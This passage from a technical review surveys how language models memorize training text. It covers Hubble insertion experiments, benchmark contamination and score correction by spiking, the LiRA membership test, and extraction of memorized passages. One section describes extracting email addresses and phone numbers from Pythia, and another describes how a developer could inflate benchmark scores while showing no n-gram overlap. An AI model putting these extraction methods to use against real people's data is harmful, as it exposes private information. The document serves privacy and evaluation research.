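| | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Llama 3, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.2% | 10.5% |
| Copying of events | 2.3% | 5.9% (6.9% in the paper's introduction) |
| Copying of characters | 4.5% | 15.6% |

The smaller model almost never copied text but sometimes copied events and characters. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, literal copying fell while non-literal copying rose. Blocking a model from outputting n-grams from protected books reduced only literal copying. Anyone who relies on string matching alone could therefore conclude that a safeguard had solved the problem when the model was still copying events and characters.

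The measure of events is less precise than string matching. Its F1 score against human annotators was 0.76, compared with 0.96 for characters. It also provides weaker evidence about the training data. A model can learn a famous plot from reviews and study guides, so repeating the plot does not establish that the novel itself was in the training data.

### The dispute over removed texts

Researchers who extract a long passage usually infer that it was in the training data. Liu and colleagues tested this by removing passages and retraining. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and checked the first 50 tokens of every document. If a model, given the first 25 tokens, exactly completed the next 25, they put the sequence on a removal list. The list for the 1.6-billion-parameter model had about 152,000 sequences. They deleted the matching text from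 the training data, trained a model from scratch and gave it the same prompts. They repeated this with increasingly strict filters, which deleted any 50-token window that shared a shorter run of tokens with a listed sequence.

| Shared run that triggers deletion | Training tokens kept | Listed sequences the new model still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copies only) | 99.95% | 40.1% |
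| 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 69% | 1.1% |

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-copy version with a different model of about 1 billion parameters, removing 1,000 sequences the model had memorized. The memorized documents were often software licences and other boilerplate.

Cooper and colleagues dispute that this makes extraction unreliable evidence of memorization. They argue that Liu and colleagues left near-duplicates in the training data, so the removed texts were not true non-members. One of these texts was the opening of the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. Deleting one exact version leaves in the data the many web pages that quote it with a different capital letter or an ellipsis, and a model that completes it after training on those pages has memorized it in the ordinary sense. Cooper and colleagues also point out that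 the failure of one extraction procedure is not evidence against another that compares each result with matched controls.

The two papers, both co-written by Percy Liang, disagree more about what to conclude than about the facts. Liu and colleagues themselves reported finding near-duplicates for each of the few randomly chosen sequences they checked. They concluded, as Cooper and colleagues do, that n-gram overlap is a poor definition of membership.

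The objection works well against the 40% figure but not against the 1% figure. In their own tests of near-verbatim copying, Cooper and colleagues allow up to five token edits in a 50-token passage. Five edits leave at least 45 tokens unchanged and split them into at most six runs, so one run must have at least eight tokens. The 5-token filter would therefore have deleted every near-duplicate of that kind. Most of the text the new model could still complete was predictable, such as the alphabet, the ten times table and repeated headings. Matched controls would identify these as predictable, so they don't undermine extraction as evidence either. The experiment does show that an exact completion doesn't prove that the exact string was in the training data.

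A second experiment in the same paper shows how someone could exploit this gap. Liu and colleagues took recent texts of about 1,000 characters and created up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, for example by replacing about half of the tokens with random ones. After fine-tuning on these copies, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could output one of the original texts word for word. A developer could train on a benchmark this way and still accurately report no n-gram overlap.

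### What "in the training data" has to specify

Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, imagines an author named Paul who sues a developer and receives ten trillion tokens of training data to inspect. He can search for his article, but a simple search will miss paraphrases, translations and copies with different capitalization. He has to decide which of these count as his article before he can say whether the data includes it.

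Researchers differ on how closely a text must match the corpus to count as a member, so the same text can be a member in one study and a non-member in another. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) created non-members by changing one word in a training sentence, such as "house" to "cottage", and checking that the new sentence did not appear in the corpus. Two of twelve altered famous lines turned out to be variants that people had already written. Under a definition that allows a one-word change, all the altered sentences are members.

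A test's error rate can depend heavily on whether the definition of a match is exact or near-verbatim. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) examined news passages that were not in the training data but had near-duplicates there, different enough to survive standard deduplication. A membership test set to flag 1% of non-members flagged 59% of these passages. Those are false positives under an exact definition, but many of them may be correct detections under a near-verbatim one.

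A claim that a text was in the training data should therefore state how long a matching passage must be, how similarity is measured and how much difference is allowed, whether the search ignored case, formatting and language, and which training data it covered, including fine-tuning data. The right settings depend on the dispute. For a claim that a model copied a novel's text, requiring a match of 50 tokens and allowing a few edits is reasonable. A benchmark needs a definition based on meaning, because a translated question can still reveal its answer. Neither the 50-token minimum nor the allowance for edits works for a phone number, because the number is far shorter than 50 tokens and changing a single digit makes it someone else's.

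## Experiments that insert known text into training data

A search of the training data can show how many copies of a text it contains, but not how those copies affected the model. A passage with many copies on the web also tends to be famous, often quoted or easy to predict, and any of these could lower the model's loss on it. Researchers who train their own models can rule out these explanations by adding texts and choosing at random how many copies of each to add. If texts with sixteen copies then have a lower average loss than texts with none, the copies caused the difference.

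### The design of Hubble

Wei and colleagues trained the Hubble models in pairs. They trained the standard model in each pair on English web text, and the perturbed model on the same text in nearly the same order, plus text they inserted. The four main pairs combined two model sizes (1 billion and 8 billion parameters) with two amounts of training text (100 billion and 500 billion tokens).

The researchers inserted each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with the number chosen at random. The texts inserted zero times serve as matched controls because they come from the same collections as the others. The copies totaled about 80 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one. To keep the counts accurate, the researchers searched the web text for the longer texts and deleted 7,540 documents that overlapped with them. Short test items match web pages too easily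 for this method, so the researchers instead dropped any item that already appeared word for word in the web text.

Two checks support the design. Membership tests on a standard model, trained without the inserted texts, gave AUCs between 0.45 and 0.55, so the inserted texts could not be identified from their content alone. The researchers also trained three smaller models, each with only the copyright, the privacy or the benchmark texts inserted into its training data. The results matched those of the model with all three, so the kinds of text did not noticeably interfere with each other.

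### One set of insertions, several instruments

In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, loss on Wikipedia passages changed at 4 copies, but exact reproduction changed only at 16. To test exact reproduction, the researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and compared its continuation with the original. They also took many pairs of sentences with the same meaning, inserted one sentence from each pair into the training data, and checked which of the two the model gave a higher probability. At 4 copies, models began to give the inserted sentence a higher probability.

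The researchers also ran membership tests on the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens. The table gives AUCs for the loss test and for Min-K%++, which uses only the least probable tokens of a text after adjusting each token's probability for how spread out the model's predictions are at that point.

| Copies | Little-read books: loss | Little-read books: Min-K%++ | Biographies: loss | Biographies: Min-K%++ | MMLU items: loss | MMLU items: Min-K%++ |
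|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.545 | 0.538 | 0.571 | 0.529 | 0.580 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.620 | 0.652 | 0.686 | 0.628 | 0.731 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.813 | 0.897 | 0.892 | 0.857 | 0.943 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.949 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.986 |

Both tests are close to guessing on all three kinds of text with a single copy and nearly perfect with 64. In between, performance depends heavily on the kind of text. At 16 copies, the loss test has an AUC of 0.90 on biographies but only 0.73 on book passages, so a test that works well on personal records may miss many books. Performance also depends on model size. On the 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same data, the loss test reached an AUC of only 0.73 on book passages, even with 64 copies.

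The researchers expected models to memorize popular books better than little-read ones because the web discusses popular books more. They found no noticeable difference in the smaller models and only a slight one in the larger models. They had already removed overlapping documents, so this suggests that famous books are at risk mainly because the web contains many copies of their text, and much less because people write about them.

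### Corpus size and timing

On nearly every task, the same number of copies had a weaker effect in the larger training set. Wei and colleagues call this dilution. A copy count, such as "the article appeared 16 times", is therefore not enough to predict memorization without the size of the training set. The experiment does not show exactly why dilution happens, because in a training set five times as large, each text is a smaller share of the total and the gaps between its copies are also about five times as long.

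Memorization also depends on when the texts appear in training. The researchers trained six more models of 1 billion parameters and inserted the texts only during a particular half or quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the final model showed no memorization on their tests. When they came in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model trained with the copies spread throughout. In versions of the models saved during training, memorization rose while the copies were being inserted and then declined.

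Wei and colleagues advise developers to dilute sensitive text and place it early in training. They also describe their tests as lower bounds on memorization, so a model that passes may still have memorized some of the text.

Removing text after training was less successful. The researchers tried three ways to make the largest model forget half of the texts with 256 copies while keeping the other half. Every method also damaged the model's memory of the half it was supposed to keep.

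### Personal details

How often an attack on the biographies succeeded depended on what the attacker already knew. An attacker who had all of Dora Sloan's biography up to the missing detail would succeed almost every time with the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, once the training data contained 16 copies of the biography. The attacker would succeed much less often with only her name.

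The models also recalled some details more readily than others. They could supply email addresses under every kind of prompt. They could complete the long identification number when the prompt contained the preceding text, but not when it contained only the name, where they tended to continue with a generic statement. When the prompt contained only a name and nationality, they picked the right occupation from a list less than half the time, even for biographies with many copies. A report that a model "memorized a record" should therefore state which details the model produced and what the prompt contained.

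A model can answer some questions correctly without having memorized the answers. The standard models had never seen the biographies, but they could sometimes give a person's nationality from the name, because names and nationalities are correlated. A privacy test needs the accuracy of such models as a baseline, because otherwise it will count correct guesses as leaks.

Exact copies are also unrealistic, because different web pages describe the same person in different words. The researchers therefore trained more models on biographies with every copy worded differently. When an attacker knew everything except one detail, accuracy fell from 100% to 89%. But when the attacker knew only the name, the larger model trained on reworded biographies was more accurate than the one trained on exact copies, at least for biographies with many copies. Varied wording seems to make a fact easier to retrieve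 in new contexts, a risk that a measure based on verbatim text would miss because there is no single string to reproduce.

The models also leaked some information that the training data never stated directly. The researchers inserted conversations in which each speaker played an assigned character, but left out the descriptions of the characters. Given a description and ten usernames, the best model chose the right username 34% of the time for conversations inserted 64 times, compared with 10% by chance. When the researchers instead gave a username and asked for the matching description, accuracy was close to chance.

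### Test items and test scores

A single inserted copy of a test item raised accuracy on three benchmarks (PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA) for Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens. On other items from the same benchmarks, the perturbed models usually did no better than the standard models, and on WinoGrande they did worse. Models trained on reworded MMLU questions scored no better than chance on the originals. In Spiesberger and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, by contrast, reworded items raised scores even on items with no duplicate. One possible reason for the difference is that fine-tuning comes at the end of training and concentrates on a small amount of text. Another is that the Hubble models were too weak to benefit, since even the larger standard model trained on 100 billion tokens scored only 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

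The oddest result came from WinoGrande, whose items come in pairs that differ slightly and have opposite answers. An invented example is "Ann lent Beth a coat because _ was cold" and "Ann lent Beth a coat because _ had a spare". The researchers inserted only one sentence from each pair, and the models did worse on the other sentence than on unrelated unseen items, presumably because they repeated the name they had memorized.

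The researchers also inserted some WinoGrande items as completed sentences and others as multiple-choice questions. When they tested the model on inserted items in the other format, accuracy was lower than on items it had never seen. For items inserted as multiple-choice questions and tested as sentences, accuracy fell further as the number of copies rose. Contamination can therefore lower a score, so correctly detecting WinoGrande in a model's training data does not show whether the reported score is too high or too low.

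### How score inflation fades

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured how score inflation depends on model size, the number of copies and the amount of training text. They mixed questions from seven benchmarks, kept 10,000 out of training and inserted between 4 and 144 copies of each of the others. Inflation is the difference in accuracy between the inserted and held-out questions. They first removed near-duplicate questions, which they found in all the benchmarks.

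The amount of training is given as a multiple of the "Chinchilla" amount, about 20 tokens per parameter, which a 2022 study found to be the most efficient use of computation. Contamination had a large effect on models trained with exactly that amount.

| Model size | Held-out questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
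| 774 million parameters | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion parameters | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Developers now usually train for much longer than this, and longer training reduced the effect. For the smallest model, 12 copies spread through training raised accuracy by 18 percentage points at twice the Chinchilla amount but had no detectable effect at 15 times. In another run, the researchers inserted all the copies early, between one and two times the Chinchilla amount, and then continued training on clean text. By seven times the Chinchilla amount, even 144 copies of a question no longer gave an advantage.

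The model's loss on the contaminated questions rose to the level of the clean ones only if the later text was new. When the researchers instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, the loss stopped rising before it reached that level. Copies spread evenly through training had a larger effect than copies that came mostly at the end, so the effect does not depend only on how recently the model saw a question.

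The researchers also inserted four copies of four benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 points, but 87% of that gain had disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. *Train Once, Answer All* reports consistent results. In a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, trained on seven times the Chinchilla amount of data, 4 copies raised accuracy by about 1 point and 144 copies by 19 points.

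Bordt and colleagues offer a partial explanation. A common training method, AdamW, shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at each step, a process known as weight decay. Each step multiplies them by 1 − γλ, where γ is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting. The direct contribution of an update made at step s is therefore multiplied, by step t, by

(1 − γₛ₊₁λ) × (1 − γₛ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − γₜλ)

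With a constant learning rate γ of 0.0003 and weight decay λ of 0.1, each factor is 0.99997, and about 5% of an update's contribution remains after 100,000 steps. In experiments, the smallest model always forgot faster than this formula predicts. If that also holds for large models, OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. These estimates are rough because early updates also affect later ones, and that influence does not decay in the same way.

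Whether a model has "forgotten" inserted text depends on how forgetting is measured. Hubble trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 22 times the Chinchilla amount of data, yet the loss test still had an AUC of 0.75 on MMLU items with 64 copies and 1.0 on those with 256. Those copies were spread throughout training, and loss can reveal traces that are too weak to change an answer. Bordt and colleagues warn against applying their results to privacy, since unusual strings may behave differently from test questions. *Train Once, Answer All* gives this warning some support, because the artificial strings it inserted were easiest to memorize when they were made of rare tokens.

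### When the model has to write out the answer

These benchmarks mostly ask a model to choose among a few given answers, so contamination only has to make the right answer more probable than the others. Many newer tests require a full solution. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) studied this case with MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. The researchers trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on the Chinchilla amount of training data, with up to 3,162 copies of the whole test set included. They trained separate models for each number of copies, which gives a cleaner comparison than mixing copy counts in one model but limited them to small models.

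With up to about 10 copies in the training data, scores stayed near those of uncontaminated models, but at around 100 copies they rose sharply. The rise came from memorizing the particular problems, since models trained on up to 316 copies solved practically none after the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up around 21% of the smallest model's training data and 2% of the largest's. In Hubble, all the insertions together made up less than 0.1% of the training data. The threshold of 100 copies is therefore weak evidence of how many copies would inflate a commercial model's score.

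Loss responded much sooner than the score. The researchers fitted the loss on the test set with the formula

loss = E + C₀ × C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computation used in training, and C₀ and α are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. Without contamination, E was 3.594. Nearly every model trained with even one copy of the test set had a lower loss than that. According to the formula, then, no amount of training on the clean data could match the effect of a single copy. That conclusion relies on extending a curve far beyond the five small models used to fit it. The comparison between the two measures is more secure, and it shows that contamination can lower the loss on a benchmark considerably while leaving the score almost unchanged.

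Further training could reduce the effect or reverse its direction. Training on additional new text improved the loss on MATH for clean models but worsened it for heavily contaminated ones, because it diluted the copies. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems helped models with fewer than 10 copies and harmed those with more. But in 14 of 17 conditions, fine-tuning improved the loss on problems with changed numbers, which suggests that the harmed models were learning mathematics while forgetting the test problems. A drop in a benchmark score after fine-tuning may therefore mean that an inflated score has become more accurate.

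Sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, also affects scores on written answers. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), and at temperature 1 it draws tokens according to their probabilities. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved scores at low contamination but cut them by a factor of up to 40 at high contamination.

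This is largely because the probability of reproducing a solution is the product of its token probabilities. If a model gives each token of a memorized solution a probability of 0.99, it will always reproduce the solution at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it will reproduce a 100-token solution about 37% of the time and a 400-token solution about 2% of the time. The researchers found a similar dependence on length in their largest model with 316 copies, where raising the temperature to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% for solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% for solutions of 400 tokens.

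Some memorized solutions are less fragile, because a model often assigns higher probabilities to later tokens in a text it has memorized. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss at the t-th token as E + A × t^(−α), with a new set of fitted constants. If E is above zero, the probability of completing the solution falls exponentially with its length. If E is close to zero and α is greater than 1, the losses add up to a finite total, so the probability levels off above zero and the model could reproduce even long solutions at temperature 1.

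The researchers suggest that a sharp drop in accuracy at high temperature could help expose contamination. But a model that solves problems by reasoning can also make more mistakes at high temperature. The experiment did not test whether temperature can distinguish the two cases, because models this small could solve hardly any MATH problems without having seen them in training.

The study also found a measurement error unrelated to contamination. A widely used program for grading MATH answers gave the benchmark's own reference solutions a score of only about 70%, because it removed a marker it needed to recognize the answers. The program's developers have since corrected the error, which was larger than many of the contamination effects researchers are trying to measure.

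### Correcting a score by spiking

Developers can also use insertion to correct a contaminated score. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) propose "spiking", in which developers insert known numbers of copies of some test items and keep others out. Developers can use these items to estimate how a membership score relates to actual contamination, then apply that relationship to items whose history they do not know.

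The correction uses two estimates for each item. The first, m, is the probability that the item was in the training data. The researchers compute a membership score such as Min-K%++ and convert it to this probability with a two-parameter curve fitted to the spiked items. The second, c, is the probability that the model would have answered correctly without contamination. They estimate it from how confidently another language model answers the item, again with a curve fitted to items of known status. The observed result, y, is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

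There are four ways to calculate the benchmark score. Without correction, it is the average of y. Down-weighting gives each item a weight of 1 − m, so that items that were probably in the training data count for less. Imputation ignores the observed answers and averages c. The combined method averages

m × c + (1 − m) × y

so it relies on the prediction for items that are probably contaminated and on the actual answer for items that are probably clean. Here is an invented benchmark with four items.

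| Item | Observed result (y) | Probability of contamination (m) | Predicted chance of a correct answer without it (c) | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

The uncorrected score is 75%. Down-weighting gives 60%, imputation 47.5% and the combined method 50.5%.

To compare the methods' accuracy, the researchers used the largest Hubble pair. They repeatedly drew tests of 500 items, 30% of which had been in the perturbed model's training data, and treated the standard model's score on the same items as correct. The table shows each method's root-mean-square error on MMLU, in percentage points.

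| Contaminated items | No correction | Down-weighting | Imputation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Easy items, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium items, 64 or 256 copies | 10.3 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Hard items, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 10.5 | 15.4 |

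When contamination is random and heavy, the combined method removes most of the error. If 30% of items are contaminated, an error of 13.1 points means that accuracy on those items rose by about 44 points. With one copy, the error is small and correction hardly reduces it.

The correction methods work much less well when contamination depends on item difficulty. If the contaminated items are easy ones that the model would have answered correctly anyway, the uncorrected score is almost right and every correction makes it less accurate. If they are hard, even the best method is wrong by more than 10 points. Developers usually do not know which case applies. The best method also varies between benchmarks. On PopQA with heavy random contamination, the combined method had an error of 9.1 points, compared with only 1.4 for imputation.

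Calibration requires far fewer clean, unpublished test items than testing the model on them directly. Down-weighting worked with only ten spiked examples, whereas a score based on ten new questions would have a standard error of about 16 points. The examples do not have to come from the same benchmark. Down-weighting with a closely related membership score reduced the error on heavily contaminated MMLU from 13.1 to 5.5 points when the score was calibrated on Wikipedia passages, and to 4.7 points when it was calibrated on MMLU itself. At 16 copies, however, the Wikipedia calibration gave an error of 6.9 points, slightly worse than no correction.

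Wei and colleagues tested only exact copies. A reworded or translated item can raise a score without lowering the loss on the original wording, as in the Arabic MMLU experiment. The method would then give the item a low m and leave most of the inflation in the score. Spiking also requires the developer's cooperation, since nobody else can add text to the training data.

### Applying the results to other models

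Insertion gives strong evidence of causation in the models tested, but the numbers may not carry over to commercial models. Hubble's larger training set is about a thirtieth the size of Llama 3's, which had 15 trillion tokens. Commercial models are also larger than Hubble's. Larger models memorize text from fewer copies, but larger training sets dilute the text, so these two differences have opposite effects. When Bordt and colleagues increased model size and training data together, benchmark score inflation showed no consistent trend. These experiments therefore don't show how many copies of a novel a frontier model needs to memorize it.

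Commercial developers also train their models further after pretraining, to follow instructions, refuse some requests and solve problems, but the Hubble models had no such training. The fine-tuning experiment on MATH shows that later training can hide or erase the effects of earlier contamination, but it covered only one kind of fine-tuning on very small models.

Unlike inserted copies, natural ones also vary in wording, may cluster in time and are more common for some texts than others. Hubble shows how hard overlap between texts is to control. One of its benchmarks, ELLie, contained many items that began with the same sentence, and random assignment put some of them in the zero-copy group and others in groups with many copies. The perturbed models scored above 50% on the zero-copy items, while the standard models scored near zero, so Wei and colleagues ruled out ELLie for studying dilution.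 In one experiment in *Train Once, Answer All*, a model completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word without having seen them in exactly that form during training. A count of exact copies in web data can therefore understate how well a model can reproduce a text.

Finally, the results are averages over many texts with the same number of copies. A model can memorize one passage with 16 copies much better than another, and results from one perturbed model cannot show how it would have performed on a particular passage without those copies. Comparing it with the standard model helps, but training runs vary, so a reliable estimate for a single text requires many models trained with it and many trained without it.

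## Experiments that train many models with and without each text

The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) is a membership test that compares many models trained on a text with many trained without it. Carlini and colleagues introduced it in the 2021 paper that recommended reporting power at a low false positive rate. According to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026), LiRA is still the main benchmark for newer attacks of the same kind.

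### How LiRA works

To test whether a target model was trained on a text, the tester trains other models, called reference models, some with the text and some without it. The tester then measures the loss on the text in each group.

1. Collect a pool of texts that includes those under test.
2. Train a number of reference models, each on a random half of the pool, with a design and training procedure as close as possible to the target's.
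3. Compute each text's loss in every reference model. About half of the models trained on the text ("in") and half did not ("out"). Fit a bell curve to each group of losses.
4. Compute the text's loss in the target model, and compare the heights of the two curves at that value:

Λ = p_in(loss in the target) / p_out(loss in the target)

A ratio above 1 is evidence that the text was in the training set. Each reference model is trained on a random half of the pool, so every text is in some training sets and missing from others. *Canary in a Coalmine* (2022) explains that the same reference models therefore work for the whole pool.

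For example, an invented text might have an average loss of 3.06 in the "in" models and 3.10 in the "out" models, with a standard deviation of 0.04 in both groups. If its loss in the target is 3.04, that is 0.5 standard deviations below the first average and 1.5 below the second. The likelihood ratio is e^((1.5² − 0.5²)/2), or about 2.7, so the observed loss is about 2.7 times as likely if the target trained on the text as if it did not. LiRA in effect gives each text its own threshold, whereas the simple loss test uses one threshold for all texts.

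Carlini and colleagues also described an "offline" version that requires less computation because it uses only "out" models. It estimates how often a model that had not trained on the text would predict it as well as the target does. For the invented text, the estimate is about 7%. *Canary in a Coalmine* suggests that this version would suit a regulator who handles complaints from many people, because a new complaint requires no new training. The regulator would still need reference models that had not trained on any near-duplicate of the text, which is hard to guarantee for anything widely copied on the web.

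### Results from thousands of small models

Hayes and colleagues (2025) ran the first large-scale test of LiRA on language models. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text from the C4 dataset. Each attack used 128 reference models, about 64 of which had trained on any given text. In the main experiment, each model made one pass over the amount of text that the Chinchilla scaling rule recommends for its size, which was about 20 billion tokens for the largest.

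| Parameters | 10 million | 85 million | 302 million | 489 million | 604 million | 1,018 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

No AUC reached 0.7. If the gap between the "in" and "out" averages were the same for every text, an AUC of 0.7 would mean a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The AUC did not rise steadily with model size, but the larger models were also trained on more text. When the researchers trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts, the AUC did rise with size.

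The low figures do not seem to come from having too few reference models. For a model with 140 million parameters, LiRA's AUC rose from 0.594 with four reference models to 0.678 with 64, but stayed below 0.7 even with more. The AUC of a rival attack, RMIA, which also compares each text's score with the scores of other texts, rose from 0.643 to 0.658. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, object that this version of RMIA departed from the published method, but agree that the two attacks perform about equally well with many reference models.

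Hayes and colleagues present their results as an upper limit on what weaker attacks can achieve. This is a reasonable expectation, but they have not proved it. LiRA's AUC on the same models was only 0.576 when it used their raw output scores instead of the loss, so the choice of signal affects the result, and some other signal might do better than loss.

Training on the same texts repeatedly made membership much easier to detect. With about 500,000 texts, the AUC for the model with 140 million parameters was 0.604 after one pass through the data, 0.864 after two and close to 1 after thirteen. With about 7 million texts, the AUC rose only from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes. This fits the Hubble results for texts with many copies. LiRA's success on a small model trained for many passes is therefore weak evidence that it would work on a model trained on most of its data only once.

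AUC is an average over many texts, and the verdicts on single texts were unstable. Hayes and colleagues trained several target models on the same data with different random seeds, which changed the order of the texts. Many verdicts varied so much between seeds that they were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips.

A further experiment used each of 128 models in turn as the target. The ratio Λ can be converted into a probability of membership, p_in / (p_in + p_out), where 0.5 means no information. For texts that the target had trained on, this probability averaged 0.543. The standard deviation for the same text across targets averaged 0.143, which is enough to move many texts across 0.5. In the invented example, the verdict changes at a loss of 3.08, and 31% of models trained on the text would be wrongly classified as not trained on it.

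Part of this variation comes from timing. LiRA detected texts more easily when they appeared late in training, and the random seed can change when a text appears. A lawsuit or privacy complaint usually concerns one finished model, and nobody can retrain it many times to check whether LiRA's result stays the same.

### The same texts under both attacks

Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the texts with the highest LiRA scores are easy to extract. They took a model with 140 million parameters, trained for one pass on about 7 million texts, and selected the 1,000 highest-scoring texts. Of these, 713 were in the training set and 287 were not.

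The pool contained equal numbers of members and non-members, so a member was about 2.5 times as likely as a non-member to get one of these top scores. That is weak evidence of membership, even though these were the most confident of about 14 million verdicts. In an archive where 1% of texts were members, about one in 40 of the texts with such scores would be a member.

The researchers then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and computed the probability of the next 50. If a suffix has probability p in one attempt, the chance of at least one exact copy in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.9 gives

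n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − p)

Even for the member that was easiest to extract, p was only about 10⁻⁵, so n is about 2.303 / 0.00001, or 230,000 attempts. The paper gives this member's negative log-probability as "approximately 5", which must be a base-10 logarithm, since with natural logarithms p would be 0.0067 and about 340 attempts would be enough.

The count assumes the attacker samples at random. A probability of 10⁻⁵ over 50 tokens is an average of 0.79 per token, so the model might still reproduce this text under greedy decoding.

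Hayes and colleagues conclude that membership inference and extraction capture different signals related to memorization. Arithmetic supports part of this conclusion by showing that training can make a text detectable without making it extractable, as with Text B. For the invented text with an average loss of 3.06 with training and 3.10 without, training makes a 50-token suffix about 7.4 times as probable. LiRA can detect that increase, but the suffix still has a probability below 10⁻⁶⁶.

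The two attacks should agree more when a text appears many times, as some did in Hubble, because the gain can then be large enough to make the text easy to both detect and extract. They can respond to the same gain and still disagree about most texts that a model saw only once.

The experiment cannot show how far LiRA and extraction disagree in general, because it covers one small model after one pass over its training data, when gains are small. It also tests only the texts that LiRA ranked highest, so it cannot show whether the texts that are easiest to extract have high LiRA scores. If the model had memorized almost nothing well enough to output it, any choice of 1,000 texts would have given the same result.

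Results depend heavily on the choice of texts. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) attacked GPT-Neo models with 1,000 passages from their training data. The 125-million-parameter model, slightly smaller than the one Hayes and colleagues tested, gave the exact 50-token suffix as its top candidate for 19.8% of the passages. Each passage appeared verbatim only once in the training data, but the benchmark's creators had chosen passages that were fairly easy to extract. A fair comparison would run both attacks on a random sample of members and on texts with known numbers of copies.

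### Extraction where membership scores are weak

Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, studied the opposite case, in which extraction succeeds although membership inference is weak on average. He took 500 documents from the Pile, the public training set of the Pythia models. Each document contained an email address or phone number. He gave the model the text just before this identifier and sampled 32 continuations. A document counted as leaked if the model produced the exact identifier after that text but not after an unrelated prefix.

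Pythia-6.9B leaked the identifier in 83 of the 500 documents (16.6%). The rate was 35.8% when the prefix was code or markup and 12.1% when it was prose. Maricato tested on a separate set of documents whether such samples help to identify members. Adding them to a classifier that saw only the text raised its AUC by at most 0.016, and the confidence intervals for the increase included zero.

An average membership result near chance therefore doesn't guarantee that a model won't reveal someone's address. An email address is also much shorter than a 50-token suffix, so a smaller gain can make it extractable. If the prefix contains a person's name and their employer's web domain, the model may be able to guess the address. The control with an unrelated prefix would not detect this, so some of the 83 cases may be good guesses. Maricato did not use LiRA or run both tests on the same documents, so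 his results complement the comparison by Hayes and colleagues but do not replicate it.

### Membership scores as a filter for extraction

Since the first extractions from GPT-2, attackers have used membership scores to choose among generated candidates. If these scores contained much information that generation probability lacks, they should make this choice more accurate.

Al Sahili and colleagues found that membership scores were only slightly better than generation probability at identifying the exact suffix of a passage. For each of their 1,000 passages, they generated 20 candidate suffixes from a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters and ranked them with eleven scores. Ranking by generation probability put the exact suffix first for 50.8% of passages, and ranking by the best membership score did so for 51.0%. On a larger set of 15,000 passages, the figures were 49.0% and 49.2%.

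Membership scores helped somewhat more in deciding whether to accept the top candidate. Generation probability distinguished right from wrong candidates with an AUC of 0.826. The best score, which compares the suffix's probability with and without its prefix, reached 0.879 and is close to the correction for common text that Tiwari and colleagues proposed. With a threshold that accepts 5% of wrong candidates, generation probability would keep about 189 of the 508 correct suffixes and the best score about 208. Either would raise the share of accepted suffixes that are correct from about half to nearly nine in ten, but would discard most of the correct ones.

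These AUCs are not comparable with LiRA's because the "non-members" here are wrong continuations that the model produced after a genuine training prefix, and these are easier to reject than ordinary unseen texts. The study also used no reference models. Nearly all of its scores are computed from the token probabilities that determine extraction, which probably explains why they add so little. LiRA might add more, since it separately estimates the probability that a model would give the text without training on it, but that would require training the reference models.

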